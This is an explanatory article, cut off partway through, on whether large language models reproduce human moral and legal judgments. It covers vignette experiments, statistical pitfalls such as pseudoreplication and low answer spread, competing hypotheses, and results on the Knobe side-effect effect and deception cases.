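# Do large language models mimic human moral and legal psychology, and what would a mismatch imply?

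## How moral and legal judgment is studied in people and in language models

Moral and legal psychology is the study of how people decide whether someone acted intentionally, caused a harm, gave consent, broke a rule or deserves punishment. Over several decades, psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars have developed many test cases, most of them short stories followed by a question. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same cases to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and comparing the models' answers with people's.

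Some of these researchers hope that a model can stand in for human participants, who are slow and expensive to recruit. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes their test, which is to keep the design and the statistics, replace the human answers with the model's, and see whether the conclusions stay the same. Others want to understand the models themselves, so a mismatch can be as informative to them as a match. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) makes the same distinction, requiring evidence that model and human answers correspond for claims about people but not for claims about AI behaviour. The main question here belongs to the second group. It is unclear whether the mechanisms psychologists have proposed for human moral and legal judgments also explain what a model does.

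### Vignette experiments

The basic tool is the vignette experiment. Participants read short stories that differ in one controlled respect and then answer a question about them. Each version of the story is a condition, and the effect is the difference in answers between conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń. Participants read about Ms. Russel, who owns a strawberry farm where the pickers live beside a river. The river flooded their lodgings two years ago. She took precautions in the two seasons after that, and no flood came. This year she leaves the temporary barriers in storage and spends part of the money saved on the workers' kitchens. In one condition, the river stays low. In the other, a sudden downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die. Participants in both conditions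 then estimate the objective likelihood of a flood that year.

Both groups read the same story up to the ending, and each person is randomly assigned one of the two endings, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, temper and everything else. If their estimates differ by more than chance would produce, the ending caused the difference. The second ending contains both a flood and three deaths, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these mattered. A third condition, with a flood that hurt nobody, would separate their effects. Many experiments therefore vary several factors at once and test every combination. For example, two causal structures, two patterns of rule-breaking and four stories make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 conditions.

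When each participant reads only one version, the design is between-subjects. In a within-subjects design each participant reads several, sometimes side by side. The choice matters more than it may seem. A between-subjects test can catch an influence that participants would disown if they noticed it. A side-by-side test shows them what has changed, and so reveals whether they think the change ought to count. Suppose the ending moved the estimates in the first design and not in the second. One could then argue that people do not regard the outcome as relevant to the earlier probability, and that the first result was a mistake in applying the concept. (One could also reply that people who see both versions simply try to look consistent.)

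Answers are usually numbers on a rating scale, often from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). Some studies use yes-or-no answers or a choice among labels such as forbidden, permissible and obligatory.

Researchers use experiments rather than asking people how they reach their judgments because people are poor at reporting this. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, cite evidence that people overestimate how well they can explain things and have little access to some of the processes behind their responses. Comparing groups in an experiment can reveal an influence that no single participant is aware of.

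The method has known weaknesses. Vignettes are brief and abstract, and a person's verdict on a story may be a poor guide to what they would do in a courtroom or a hospital. Samples have come largely from Western, educated populations. Published effects also sometimes fail to replicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one team repeated 40 studies from the neighbouring field of experimental philosophy and about 70 per cent held up, compared with a third to a half in a well-known check of psychology. The human results in any comparison with a model are therefore also estimates.

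### Experimental jurisprudence

Many of the legal test cases come from experimental jurisprudence, which applies the methods of experimental psychology to philosophical questions about law. Its researchers study how people, usually laypeople, apply concepts such as cause, intent, consent and reasonableness.

Legal philosophers had long relied on claims about what everyone would say. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their 1959 book on causation, treated the "plain man's notions of causation" as relevant to the law. Researchers can test whether ordinary people have those notions. The answer also matters in practice, because jury instructions in the United States call on jurors to use their own everyday concept of consent, and a gap between that concept and the legal one could affect verdicts.

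*Experimental Jurisprudence* (Tobia, 2022) responds to the complaint that the field merely surveys laypeople, and defends the field as an essential branch of legal philosophy. Part of the defense is that experimenters change one feature of a case and record whether people's verdicts change, which indicates the features people rely on when they use a word like "consent". A poll records only what people say about consent. Few researchers in the field claim that the law should adopt whatever the public thinks, and several have concluded that the ordinary view is a bias to correct. So whether a language model agrees with people is a separate question from whether it is right.

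### Putting the cases to a model

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) sets out the research programme that extends these methods to AI. Machine psychology uses experiments borrowed from the behavioural sciences to examine how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. It differs from benchmarking, which scores how well a model performs, and from mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's weights and activations. It also has the practical advantage that outsiders can run the experiments on commercial models whose internals are secret.

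Experiments on language models use the same reasoning as experiments on people. A system that has a particular capacity or representation should respond differently from one that lacks it. Good controls have to rule out other ways of producing the same response. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the capacity is missing, since people who can add still sometimes get sums wrong.

Asking a model to explain its judgments is no more reliable than asking people to explain theirs. Almeida and colleagues note that models invent things, have no special insight into their own workings, and operate under safety restrictions that affect what they say about themselves. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) add that a model's written-out reasoning can omit features of the input that systematically change its answer.

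None of this requires a view on whether models have minds. This section uses words such as "judgment" and "intuition" for a model's patterns of response, whether or not any mental state underlies them. Almeida and colleagues are also neutral on this question.

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of text. In post-training, human or AI feedback then shapes how the model answers. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, one of the models that Almeida and colleagues tested, learned first from 2 trillion tokens of text, then from 27,540 sample questions and answers, and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response human raters prefer. Post-training matters in any moral experiment because, if raters reward agreeable or respectable answers, a model may give such answers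 for that reason alone.

Two settings also affect the result. A model answers by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. One of the settings, temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent and "no" 20 per cent, which is odds of four to one. The standard formula raises the odds to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. At 0.5 the odds become sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent "yes"; at 2 they fall to two to one, or about 67 per cent. At 0 the software should pick the most likely token every time, although Lin (2025) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that outputs can still vary between calls because of rounding in the arithmetic or unannounced updates to the model.

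The other setting is the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. Almeida and colleagues used it to tell each model that it was an AI reacting to vignettes on psychological scales, and to instruct it to return only a number, without explaining its reasoning. Number-only answers are easy to handle, but they leave the model no room to work through a case in writing first, which can change the answer.

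### One model, a hundred answers

To get data from a single model comparable to data from many human participants, researchers give it the same vignette repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. Almeida and colleagues, who repeated eight human experiments on four models, generated 100 responses per model for each study, except for one study with few observations per condition, for which they generated 200. Where human participants had seen several cases in a row, the researchers kept the model's earlier questions and answers in the conversation until that run ended. They discarded unusable replies, such as an essay in place of a number.

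Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) followed much the same procedure on a larger scale for *HLB*, a benchmark of human-like language use. They collected 100 responses per item from each of 20 models, with a fresh run for every trial, and compared them with responses from 1,905 people.

When one model is run a hundred times, all hundred responses come from the same network with the same training. Lin compares this to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but still only one participant. Treating the responses as if they came from independent people is pseudoreplication, and it makes the results look more certain than they are. A thousand more runs would estimate more precisely how this model responds to this wording at this temperature, but would not show how another model would respond, or the same model after a small change of phrasing.

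The spread of answers is also hard to compare between people and models. Among people, it reflects differences between individuals, along with some carelessness. In a model, it depends partly on temperature, a setting the experimenter chooses. Almeida and colleagues chose temperatures between 0.85 and 1.2 after a few trial runs, aiming for more varied answers, and found that a given temperature did not seem to have the same effect from one model to the next. They treat the distribution of a model's answers as akin to the answers of people in a single population, which is a reasonable working analogy but has limits. Lin (2025) concludes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model is neither an individual participant nor a population of independently varying individuals, so statistics designed for either do not automatically apply.

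Comparing conditions also assumes that changing one detail changes only that detail, which can fail to hold. Lin cites an experiment on consumer choice in which a model, told that a product cost $8 instead of $5, responded as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Similarly, a model might respond to a bad outcome as if it implied other facts that the vignette never mentions. If famous vignettes were in the training text, a human-like answer may also be little more than recall. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend new wordings, new characters and several versions of every task.

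### Measuring how close the answers are

The most common measure is the correlation of condition means. The researcher averages the human answers in each condition, does the same for the model, and calculates how closely the two lists of averages rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs of averages, plotted as points, lie on a straight upward line, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that they lie on a straight downward line. The 16-condition design above gives 16 pairs. With only two conditions the correlation is useless, because a straight line passes through any two points.

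A high correlation is easy to over-read, as three invented conditions on a 7-point scale show:

| Respondents | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Effect (3 minus 1) | Correlation with human means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Model A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Both models' ratings correlate perfectly with people's, even though Model A's effect is three times the human one and Model B rates every case two points higher. Correlation measures whether the conditions line up, and it is unaffected by either difference because the calculation subtracts each set of ratings' average and divides by its spread.

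To find Model A's exaggeration, researchers test for an interaction between condition and respondent type, that is, whether the size of the effect depends on who is answering. They pool the human and model data and fit an equation such as

answer = *a* + *b* × condition + *c* × model + *d* × (condition × model),

where "model" is 0 for a person and 1 for a model, and the three conditions are coded −1, 0 and 1. The human means give *a* = 4 and *b* = 1. For Model A, *c* is 0 and *d* is 2: each step between conditions adds two points more than it does for people. For Model B, *c* is 2 and *d* is 0, a constant shift with no interaction. The size of *d* matters more than whether it passes a test of statistical significance, because runs are cheap and, if one counts each as a participant, enough of them will make a trivial difference significant.

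Averages can also hide disagreement. If fifty people answer 2 and fifty answer 6, their mean is 4, the same as the mean of a hundred model runs that all return 4. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is about 2 for the people and 0 for the model. Researchers calculate it separately for each condition so that they don't confuse disagreement about a case with differences between cases. Duan and colleagues compare the whole distribution of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In this example it takes its maximum value, because the people and the model have no answer in common.

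## The competing hypotheses and what each predicts

Almeida and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) weigh two main hypotheses about how language models' moral and legal judgments compare with those of ordinary people. Under the close-match hypothesis, models give much the same judgments as people and show the same effects at roughly the same size. Under the sui generis hypothesis (Latin for "of its own kind"), models reach judgments by a logic of their own, so their answers differ from human ones on cases designed to reveal how people judge. A third possibility lies between these two: a model may get from case to judgment by the same logic as people, even if its hardware has little in common with a brain.

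### A close match with ordinary people

Two stages of training give some reason to expect models to match human judgment. People wrote most of the text that a model learns to predict, and a lot of it is about blame, promises, excuses and fault. A model that predicts this text well has probably picked up some of the patterns in how people judge. Post-training then rewards the answers that human raters prefer, which could pull the model further towards their views. This reason is weaker if raters simply reward agreeable answers.

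*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a newer paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then something like talking to a character in a story. The paper recommends reasoning about AI psychology in human terms, which favours some kind of match. But the match would be with one particular character. A helpful, careful assistant need not judge a case as the average person does, and its answers across a hundred conversations should vary less than the answers of a hundred people.

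The close-match hypothesis predicts that when a change to a story shifts people's judgments, it will shift models' judgments in the same direction and by about the same amount. Changes that don't affect people's judgments shouldn't affect models' judgments either. A hundred runs of a model should also produce answers about as varied as those of a hundred people. And since every model should resemble people, the models should resemble one another.

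A model could pass many of these tests on published vignettes because it had already seen them. If this memorisation account is right, the match with human answers should weaken when researchers write new stories. Almeida and colleagues found uniform, human-like answers for two older, much-cited studies, as the account predicts, but also for an experiment on deception that was still in manuscript. They conclude that exposure to the test items may be enough to produce a match but doesn't seem to be necessary.

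### The same logic on different hardware

A neural network and a brain could apply the same principles to a moral case, just as the same tax formula can be worked out on paper or in a spreadsheet. Matching answers alone don't show that they do, because different principles can give the same verdict on ordinary cases.

In the strawberry farm example from the previous section, people might blame Ms. Russel more when the flood comes than when it doesn't. The flood may make them think it had been likely all along, so that leaving the barriers in storage looks more careless. Or they may blame her for the deaths regardless of how likely they think the flood was. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding an official estimate of that year's flood risk to both versions of the story. If readers accept the estimate and the difference in blame disappears, the perceived odds were probably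 responsible. If they accept it and the difference remains, something other than the perceived odds is contributing. If the estimate removed the difference for people but not for a model, the model would be reaching its judgments differently from people, even if it matched them perfectly on the original pair of stories.

Results like this are interactions, where the effect of one factor (the flood) depends on another (the official figure). Models have done worse on interactions than on main effects, the average effects of a single factor. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* cites large replication efforts in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions. Part of the gap may come from the original findings, since published interactions tend to be less reliable among people too. Even so, a researcher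 who checks only main effects tests the part of the human pattern that models reproduce most easily.

Models can also match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and people rated a physician on six-point scales. The physician either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher when the physician reported the fraud, and all five models also gave higher ratings. Reporting didn't change people's ratings of how much the physician wanted to help others, but it raised the models' ratings of that motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also raised people's ratings of how much the physician wanted to harm a colleague by 0.66 points, while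 the models' ratings of that motive changed slightly, some up and some down.

The models' judgments matched people's on who was the better person but differed on why that person had acted. Wu and Dreher caution that this doesn't show how either people or models reached their verdicts. Respondents rated motives and character together, and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort the statistical relation between the two. Still, anyone who believes that models share the human logic has to explain why they gave the same verdict but attributed different motives.

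### A logic of their own

The sui generis hypothesis starts from the difference in how people and language models learn to make judgments. A child learns about blame partly by being blamed, and cares what happens next, whereas a language model learns by adjusting billions of numerical weights to predict text. On this view, it would be a coincidence if such different ways of learning produced all the same underlying principles, even if people and models agree on the cases people discuss most.

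Models could depart from people in two ways. A shared departure appears in the same direction across many models, so its cause should be something they have in common, such as their architecture, overlapping training text or similar post-training methods. A model-specific departure appears in only one model or family, so its cause should be something that sets that model or family apart, perhaps its size, its training data or the instructions its developer gave to raters. Both kinds can occur in the same experiment.

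In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and seven models. The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) each matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the cases. These three models agreed with one another 91 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the annotators did.

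The differences were larger when annotators and models picked the moral principles behind a verdict of wrongdoing, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles two respondents both chose, divided by the number at least one of them chose. In everyday moral cases, overlap averaged 0.69 between two of the strong models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. This looks like a shared departure, at least in the reasons the models give. The 0.69 is better evidence for it than the 0.35, because people agree so little with each other that a model could hardly agree with them much more than it does.

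High agreement among models can mislead, though. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models gave similar answers to open-ended requests, with average similarity scores between 71 and 82 per cent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still passed the original threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest. The same caution applies to vignettes. Two models will agree that an unprovoked murder is wrong, but so will almost everyone, so agreement between models is evidence of a shared departure only on cases that people answer differently.

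Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found signs of both kinds of departure in 22 models. Their dilemmas offer a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They changed the descriptions in one of three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the suffering vividly, or turning the strangers at risk into the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and so did people. Most models shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits, whereas the 132 people surveyed shifted most when the victims were family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, responding more strongly to suffering and family ties. A model's agreement with people on the unaltered dilemmas was also a poor predictor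 of whether it would shift where they did. The human survey covered only 20 scenarios, so the ranking of the three effects in people is less certain than the pattern across models.

### Experts as the comparison group

Almeida and colleagues mention another view, "Expert AI", which holds that models should be compared with experts. Models perform at expert level in many fields, and their training text includes legal treatises and moral philosophy as well as everyday argument. Model judgments that differ from those of laypeople could therefore match those of lawyers or ethicists. The view predicts that models' judgments will match experts' wherever experts and laypeople disagree.

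They left the Expert AI view untested. Their human data came from the original studies and from replications, which mostly recruited laypeople. The participants closest to legal experts were 127 students on an introductory law course at an Irish university. A proper test needs expert answers to the same vignettes, and it needs cases on which experts differ from everyone else. Such cases may be rarer than one would think, since Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection. Where experts share a lay bias, the Expert AI view and the close-match hypothesis predict the same answer.

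Later work suggests that advocates of Expert AI need to decide whether models should resemble what judges do or what the law requires of judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found that GPT-4o ignored a legally irrelevant appeal to sympathy that had swayed professional judges. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that leading models reproduce lay patterns of reasoning that diverge from legal doctrine, as the close-match hypothesis predicts.

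### The predictions side by side

| Hypothesis | Which effects appear | Size | Spread of answers | Agreement among models | Cases that separate rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | The same as in laypeople | About the same | About the same | High | Models follow laypeople |
| Same logic, different hardware | The same as in laypeople | Can be larger if models apply the logic with less noise | Can be narrower | High | Models follow laypeople |
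| Sui generis, shared departure | Some appear, others vanish or reverse | Differs from people in the same direction across models | May differ in the same way across models | Higher than agreement with people | Models part from people together |
| Sui generis, model-specific departure | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Low where they depart | Each model has its own pattern |
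| Expert AI | The same as in experts | As in experts | As in experts | High | Models follow experts where experts and laypeople differ |

The last column does most to distinguish the hypotheses. Size is harder to interpret, partly because of how researchers measure it. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two condition means divided by the standard deviation:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

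If people's average answers in two conditions differ by one point and their standard deviation is 2, *d* is 0.5. If a model's averages also differ by one point but its standard deviation is 0.5, its *d* is 2, four times as large. A report that models exaggerate an effect can therefore mean that their averages are further apart than people's, that their answers vary less, or both. With yes-or-no answers, less noise can also move the averages. Suppose 80 per cent of people say yes and the rest say no only because they misread the story. A respondent who reasoned the same way but never misread the story would say yes every time.

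In an early study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) found uniform answers of this kind. They put 14 psychology studies to GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, the answers varied so little that the planned analysis was impossible. They called this the "correct answer" effect, in which a model asked the same question many times gives nearly the same answer where people disagree. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the other eight studies, while a large replication with people reproduced it in four of those eight.

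The correct-answer effect counts against the strictest form of the close-match hypothesis, in which a model's runs resemble a human population. It doesn't settle much else, because a single consistent character, a human logic applied with little noise, or an alien logic shared by all models could each produce it. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that temperature also contributes to the effect.

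### Borrowing human explanations or building new ones

Researchers should take quite different next steps depending on which hypothesis is right. If models share the human logic, researchers can draw on decades of psychology, using mechanisms proposed for human judgment to explain and predict a model's judgments, including in cases nobody has yet put to a model. A close match in answers alone is less useful because it supports forecasts about similar cases but may not support the human explanation.

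If models depart from human psychology in the same ways, researchers would need a new theory of how language models judge. Developing it would be a large task, but one theory could cover many models. It would be worse if each model departs in its own way, because each might need a separate theory, which might no longer apply once the developer releases a successor. On the Expert AI view, researchers would still draw on psychology, but they would use studies of trained judgment.

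Some explanations of human judgment can't apply unchanged to models, even if the close-match hypothesis is broadly right. People judge rule-breaking differently when they have only four seconds to answer, but telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't reduce the computation it can do. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, argue that a model that ignores such an instruction may be applying the concept of a rule competently, even though its answers are less human-like. They distinguish conceptual competence, which means tracking the relevant features of new cases and ignoring irrelevant ones, from agreement with people.

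### An early test across eight experiments

*Exploring the psychology of GPT-4's Moral and Legal Reasoning*, the first version of the research by Almeida and colleagues, tested only GPT-4. The model's answers correlated highly with human answers but also differed systematically, and testing one model could not show whether others shared those differences. The published version added Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. It repeated eight experiments, on intentional side effects, deception, moral values, rule-breaking, hindsight (two designs), consent and causation, usually with 100 runs per model.

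These results describe models that are now retired or long superseded. In most of the experiments, the factors that influenced people also influenced the models, often more strongly, and the models' answers often varied less. Correlations with human averages ranged from about zero to 0.96 depending on the model and the experiment, and GPT-4 generally came closest to people.

Almeida and colleagues urged caution about the view that models closely match people, and concluded that models differ from people in both shared and model-specific ways. They suggested that the models' shared architecture probably causes the exaggeration found across models. The experiments can't establish that, because the models also had overlapping training text, similar post-training and the same instruction to reply only with numbers.

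The choice of experiments also limits the conclusion. The researchers took small samples from several research programmes and called the analysis exploratory, so a count of matches and mismatches among these eight experiments is weak evidence about moral psychology as a whole. Some comparisons were also very imprecise. In the consent experiment, which had nine conditions, GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.90, which includes both no relation and a very strong one.

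Many runs produced no valid response. In one hindsight experiment, 100 attempts per model yielded 99 valid responses from GPT-4, 77 from Claude 2.1, 54 from Llama 2 and 28 from Gemini Pro. Llama 2 gave no valid answers about deception, and Claude 2.1 gave none about sexual consent. Averages from fewer runs are noisier, which tends to lower a correlation, so part of GPT-4's lead may come from following the answer format more often. The missing answers may also not be random, if a model is more likely to refuse on some topics or in some conditions than others.

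The researchers had also set each model's temperature after a few trial runs and recommended that later work vary it systematically. Nunes and colleagues did so for a new group of models, trying ten temperatures on each and choosing the one whose spread of answers came closest to the human spread across 16 conditions. The best setting was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.8 for GPT-4o, so using the same temperature for every model would not have made the comparison fair. In the experiment that followed, the spread for Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 did not differ significantly from the human spread, but the answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o still varied only about half as much as people's.

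## Intentional side effects and deception: human effects made stronger

### The chairman experiment

In the philosophy of action, a side effect is a result that someone foresees but doesn't aim at. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a person can bring one about intentionally. Alfred Mele argued in 2001 that nobody can, a view he later withdrew, while Michael Bratman thought people sometimes can. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, presented a test case to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

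In the story, a vice-president proposes a new programme to the chairman of the board. In the harm version, the programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the help version, the programme benefits the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that. Each participant read one version, rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and said whether he had intentionally harmed (or helped) the environment.

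Of those who read the harm version, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read the help version said that he had helped it intentionally. This is surprising because the chairman wants the same thing in both stories and says he cares about nothing else. Knobe found the same pattern when he gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill, caring only about taking the hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of danger, 30 per cent said that he had done that intentionally. Researchers now call this pattern the Knobe effect, or the side-effect effect.

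The gap may be wider than Knobe's small sample suggested. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave a German version of the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of these, 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional and 7.5 per cent called the help intentional, a gap of 83 percentage points compared with Knobe's 59. But the effect may not hold everywhere. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), did not find it. It used a range of scenarios as well as a different population, so either could be the reason.

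### A bias or part of the concept

Knobe suggested that people may call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones because they give more blame for the bad ones than praise for the good ones. Across the two stories, people gave a lot of blame for the bad side effects (4.8 on average) and little praise for the good ones (1.4). People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. In a companion paper, *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), he concluded from four experiments that ideas of good and bad play some role in people's concept of intentional action.

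Others think the concept concerns only what a person knew and wanted, and that moral disapproval distorts how people apply it. On this view, the 82 per cent are mistaken. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman raised a different objection. As Knobe describes it in a reply, they accepted that moral considerations affect how people use the word, but doubted that this use reveals the concept. People may also read more into the chairman's attitude than the story states. For example, a reader might think that someone who knowingly damages the environment has judged the damage acceptable for the sake of his goal, whereas nobody has to make that judgement about a benefit.

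Both accounts are compatible with a language model that reproduces the Knobe effect. If moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action, a model should show the effect just from learning how people ordinarily use "intentionally". If the effect comes from an urge to blame, a model could still show it by learning from text written by people with that urge.

### The same story given to four models

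Almeida and colleagues asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 to rate how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and then to say whether he had acted intentionally. All except Llama 2 answered "yes" in every harm run and "no" in every help run. Llama 2 showed the same pattern less strongly.

Cramér's *V* can measure how strongly the answers depend on the version of the story, from 0 for no relation to 1 when the version determines every answer. It was 1 for the three uniform models and 0.39 for Llama 2, compared with about 0.59 for Knobe's original results and about 0.83 for the German ones. So three of the models exaggerated the human effect and Llama 2 understated it, but the exaggeration looks much smaller against the German sample than against Knobe's park sample.

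In the ratings, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 tended to give the chairman both more blame and more praise than people did. Claude 2.1 was the exception. It rated the praise he deserved at 3 in every run of the help scenario, and its blame and praise ratings differed much less than those of people or the other models.

Claude 2.1's answers fit poorly with Knobe's explanation as an account of models, in which a difference between blame and praise produces the difference in "intentional" answers. The model had an unusually small difference between blame and praise but the largest possible difference in "intentional" answers. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a modest difference in blame might be enough to change every answer to a yes-or-no question, but the human mechanism needs to be tested separately in each model.

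Uniform answers also make that test harder. In the German survey, people who read the harm version and called the harm intentional rated blame at 5.3 out of 6 on average, against 3.7 for those who called it unintentional. Blame and intention therefore went together even among people who read the same story. Researchers can't make this comparison for a model that always gives the same answer about intention.

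### The correct-answer effect

This uniformity is the correct-answer effect that Park and colleagues had reported in GPT-3.5, so named because the model seemed to treat matters of opinion as if they had one right answer. They counted the effect as present when at least 99 per cent of runs agreed, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. For example, they asked whether the respondent would rather kiss a favourite film star or receive $50. All 520 runs of GPT-3.5 chose the kiss, whereas people in Many Labs 2, a large replication project, split 51 to 49.

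Their version of the chairman study used a seven-point rating scale. GPT-3.5 gave the chairman the most blame possible in all 520 harm runs and the most praise possible in 516 of 520 help runs. In Many Labs 2, about half of the people gave the most blame and only 1 per cent gave the most praise. GPT-3.5's blame ratings matched the most common human answer, but its ratings showed none of the human asymmetry between blame and praise.

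Park and colleagues then reversed the order of the response options. Most of the blame answers stayed the same, with 94 per cent still at the maximum, but 96 per cent of runs now gave the chairman no praise. In both orders the model had chosen whichever praise option came last. Hundreds of identical answers can therefore reflect the layout of the question, and experimenters should vary the layout before treating such answers as a judgment.

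Almeida and colleagues compared the spread of answers within each condition to test whether only the GPT-3 family behaved like this. For the blame and praise ratings, the standard deviation among people was 1.32 in the harm condition and 1.41 in the help condition, while the models averaged 0.30 and 0.77. Gemini Pro was an exception, as its praise ratings varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 1.65. Still, the pattern appeared in models from several companies, so this departure from human answers is not limited to the GPT-3 family.

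### Larger gaps and smaller spreads

Because Cohen's *d* is a difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, low variation makes it larger. Suppose that people and a model both rate blame two points higher than praise on average. If the standard deviation is 1.4 for people, close to the actual figure, their *d* is 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. If it is 0.3 for the model, the model's *d* is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. The model's effect looks nearly five times as large, even though the difference in averages is the same.

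The ratio between a model's *d* and the human one splits into two parts:

*d* (model) / *d* (people) = [gap (model) / gap (people)] × [*SD* (people) / *SD* (model)]

If a model had a gap of 3 points and a standard deviation of 0.6, its *d* would be 5, which is 3.5 times the human value in the example. The wider gap would account for a factor of 1.5 and the smaller standard deviation for a factor of about 2.3.

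In the results of Almeida and colleagues, the *d* for blame and praise ranged from 1.58 to 11.06 across the models. The gap between conditions can't explain the highest value by itself, because the scale allows a difference of at most 6 points, which is only 4.4 times the human standard deviation (about 1.37 across the two conditions). That model's answers must also have varied less than people's. The models' average standard deviation, combined across conditions, was about 0.58, so a model with that spread and exactly the human gap would have a *d* about 2.3 times the human one.

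The statistical tests suggest that the gap itself changed little in three of the models. When Almeida and colleagues excluded Claude 2.1, the interaction between condition and respondent was significant but small (partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was 0.035). The overall difference between respondents was much larger, at 0.26, because GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 mostly gave higher ratings than humans in both conditions. Most of the apparent amplification in these ratings therefore comes from their smaller spread.

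With yes-or-no answers, we can't separate a wider gap from a smaller spread, because the proportion *p* of respondents who say yes determines the standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is about 0.38 at 82 per cent and 0 at 100 per cent, so a model that moves from 82 to 100 per cent both widens the gap and loses its spread. The percentages are the clearest result to report here.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* cites replications in which models produced significant results where the original human studies had found none. Low spread may also help explain this, because when answers barely vary, even a trivial difference between conditions can pass a significance test.

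### Forbidden, permissible and obligatory lies

The chairman experiment has only two conditions, so it can't show whether a model's averages follow people's across a range of cases. A deception experiment by Neele Engelmann, one of Almeida's co-authors, has nine conditions, with three versions of each of three stories. Respondents say whether deceiving would be forbidden, permissible (allowed but not required) or obligatory.

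In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor about her son, who has been killed in an accident. In the forbidden version, the doctor is sure she would want the truth but is too busy to comfort an upset patient. In the permissible version, she will die within the hour and the doctor wants her to go peacefully. The obligatory version changes more facts. The woman is recovering from a heart attack, any agitation would kill her, and her son has only broken his leg. Her sister, who knows about the injury, wants to make her believe he is fine.

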